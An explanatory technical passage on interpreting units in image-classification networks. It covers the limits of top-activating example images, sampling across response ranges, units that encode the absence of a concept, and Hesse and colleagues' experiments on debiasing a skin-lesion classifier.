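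The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and ranged from 71 to 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size, on a scale where 50 means a click where the response is average. People did better on networks whose features responded to small, well-defined areas, but this correlation is based on only six networks.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, but clicked least accurately on its features and agreed least about how to describe them. The clicking scores are more useful for comparing networks than for measuring understanding, because the occlusion test suggests that participants can often be right by clicking on the main object, even if they don't understand the feature.

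### A unit that responds to dogs and wheels

All these studies used the most strongly activating pictures as examples, which can hide most of what a unit does. Suppose that a unit has a response of 10 to dogs, 6 to wheels and 0 to everything else, and that the collection contains 50,000 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Response to each | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
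| Wheels | 5,000 | 6 | 30,000 |
| Neither | 44,000 | 0 | 0 |

Wheels cause three quarters of the unit's total activity, but the top 100 photographs are all dogs, and the first wheel ranks 1,001st. The top 100 would still be all dogs if the responses varied somewhat. If they followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 10 for dogs and 6 for wheels, the top 100 dogs would all be above about 11.3, and a wheel would have to be more than five standard deviations above the wheel average to rank among them.

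Borowski and colleagues note the risk that top images could miss a feature that produces 70 per cent of the maximum response. *DUNE* (2026) tries to separate the concepts mixed in one unit, such as dogs, violins and oceans. It suggests that using a broader range of responses may capture more of them. In the example above, however, extending the list from 100 photographs to 1,000 would only add more dogs.

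A more reliable approach is to sample photographs from the whole range of responses:

| How the researcher picks 100 photographs | Dogs | Wheels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest responses | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers from three bands (0–4, 4–8 and 8–12) | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 |
| At random, with chances in proportion to the response | about 25 | about 75 | 0 |

Sampling by bands shows what the unit responds to at each strength, including rare concepts. The researcher then has to count the photographs in each band to find out how much that band contributes to the unit's total response. Sampling photographs in proportion to the response shows each band's share directly, but can miss a rare concept.

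Neither method shows whether the wheels affect the network's answers. If the next layer subtracts 7 from the unit's response and sets negative results to 0, the response to dogs becomes 3 and the response to wheels becomes 0. To test whether wheels matter, the researcher could set the unit's response to 0 for photographs of wheels and see whether the class scores change. Middle bands are also harder to interpret, since a response of 6 could come from a wheel or from a half-hidden dog.

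### Units that respond when something is missing

Some units respond more strongly when a concept is missing from the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this by an intervention. A unit with response f encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a picture x, if

f(x with the concept) < f(x without it).

A network can build such a unit from a negative weight on the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or a constant.

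Their toy experiment trained a small network to tell whether a picture contained a green pixel. Every picture had between 8 and 12 other coloured pixels, made from red and blue, and half had one green pixel as well. The network's output for "no green" had a positive weight on red and blue and a negative weight on green. With made-up weights, such an output could be

response = 0.1 × (red and blue pixels) − 2 × (green pixels).

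A picture with 12 red and blue pixels and no green produces an output of 1.2, while one with 10 red and blue pixels and a green pixel produces −1. The top pictures are therefore full of red and blue, and a viewer would conclude that the output detects those colours. They also lack green, but they lack yellow, dogs and wheels too, so the viewer cannot tell which of these absences matters. The pictures with the lowest outputs all contain a green pixel, so they show what suppresses the output.

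Hesse and colleagues therefore propose looking at the pictures that lower a unit's response the most. They also compute a class's importance maps on pictures from other classes, where the suppressing concept can appear. In the toy experiment, both methods revealed the green pixel.

Sampling across the range of responses can also find it, but only if the researcher records negative values. Many networks apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, so a picture with a green pixel then gives the same value as an empty one. Hesse and colleagues point out that a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng, which uses the full range of responses, has this problem.

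A participant who uses the elimination shortcut, rejecting a photograph because it resembles the weakly activating examples, may still have learned something true about the unit, namely what suppresses it.

#### How common these units are

To test whether units in ImageNet networks encode absences, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into one corner. In ResNet-50, the average response was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it produced a very low response. The random patches control for the effect of pasting itself. By this test, 2,036 of the 2,048 units in the last layer encoded an absence.

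That number is less surprising than it seems, because the definition covers anything that lowers a unit's response, and nearly every unit with both positive and negative weights has something that does. The effect on predictions is a better measure of importance. Pasting in eight suppressing patches changed the network's answer for 84 per cent of photographs, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When the patches could only lower responses, the figures fell to 8.2 per cent for suppressing patches and 3.5 per cent for random ones. The absence of suppressing features therefore influences some answers, but most of the original effect came from what the patches added.

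#### Coloured patches on skin images

A classifier can also use the absence of a cue as a shortcut. In a public collection of skin images, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture and no malignant ones. They compared three ways of training a classifier.

The first made no correction. The second added a penalty whenever the patch influenced the output for "benign", which is the usual remedy for a cue that is present. The third also penalised the patch's influence on the output for "malignant":

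loss = classification error + λ (influence on "benign" + influence on "malignant").

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the influence is the average size of the importance values inside the patch. These are the accuracies on balanced test sets, averaged over five runs:

| Test pictures | No correction | Present cue only | Present and absent cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on benign lesions, as in training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
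| No patches | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Patches on malignant lesions | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The classifier chooses the class with the higher output, so a patch can push it towards "benign" by raising the benign output or lowering the malignant one. The usual penalty blocks only the first effect. With that penalty, the classifier recognised 17 per cent of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. Penalising both outputs raised this to 43 per cent.

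Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias because, on test pictures without patches, their classifier matches the 0.81 of one trained without any patches. A classifier that ignored patches would do about equally well in all three rows, but theirs falls from 0.89 to 0.59 when the patches move to the malignant lesions, so it still relies on them considerably. With a transformer, penalising both outputs raised the accuracy in the last row only from 0.56 to 0.60. The researchers also chose λ by testing on unbiased pictures, which someone with only a biased collection would not have.
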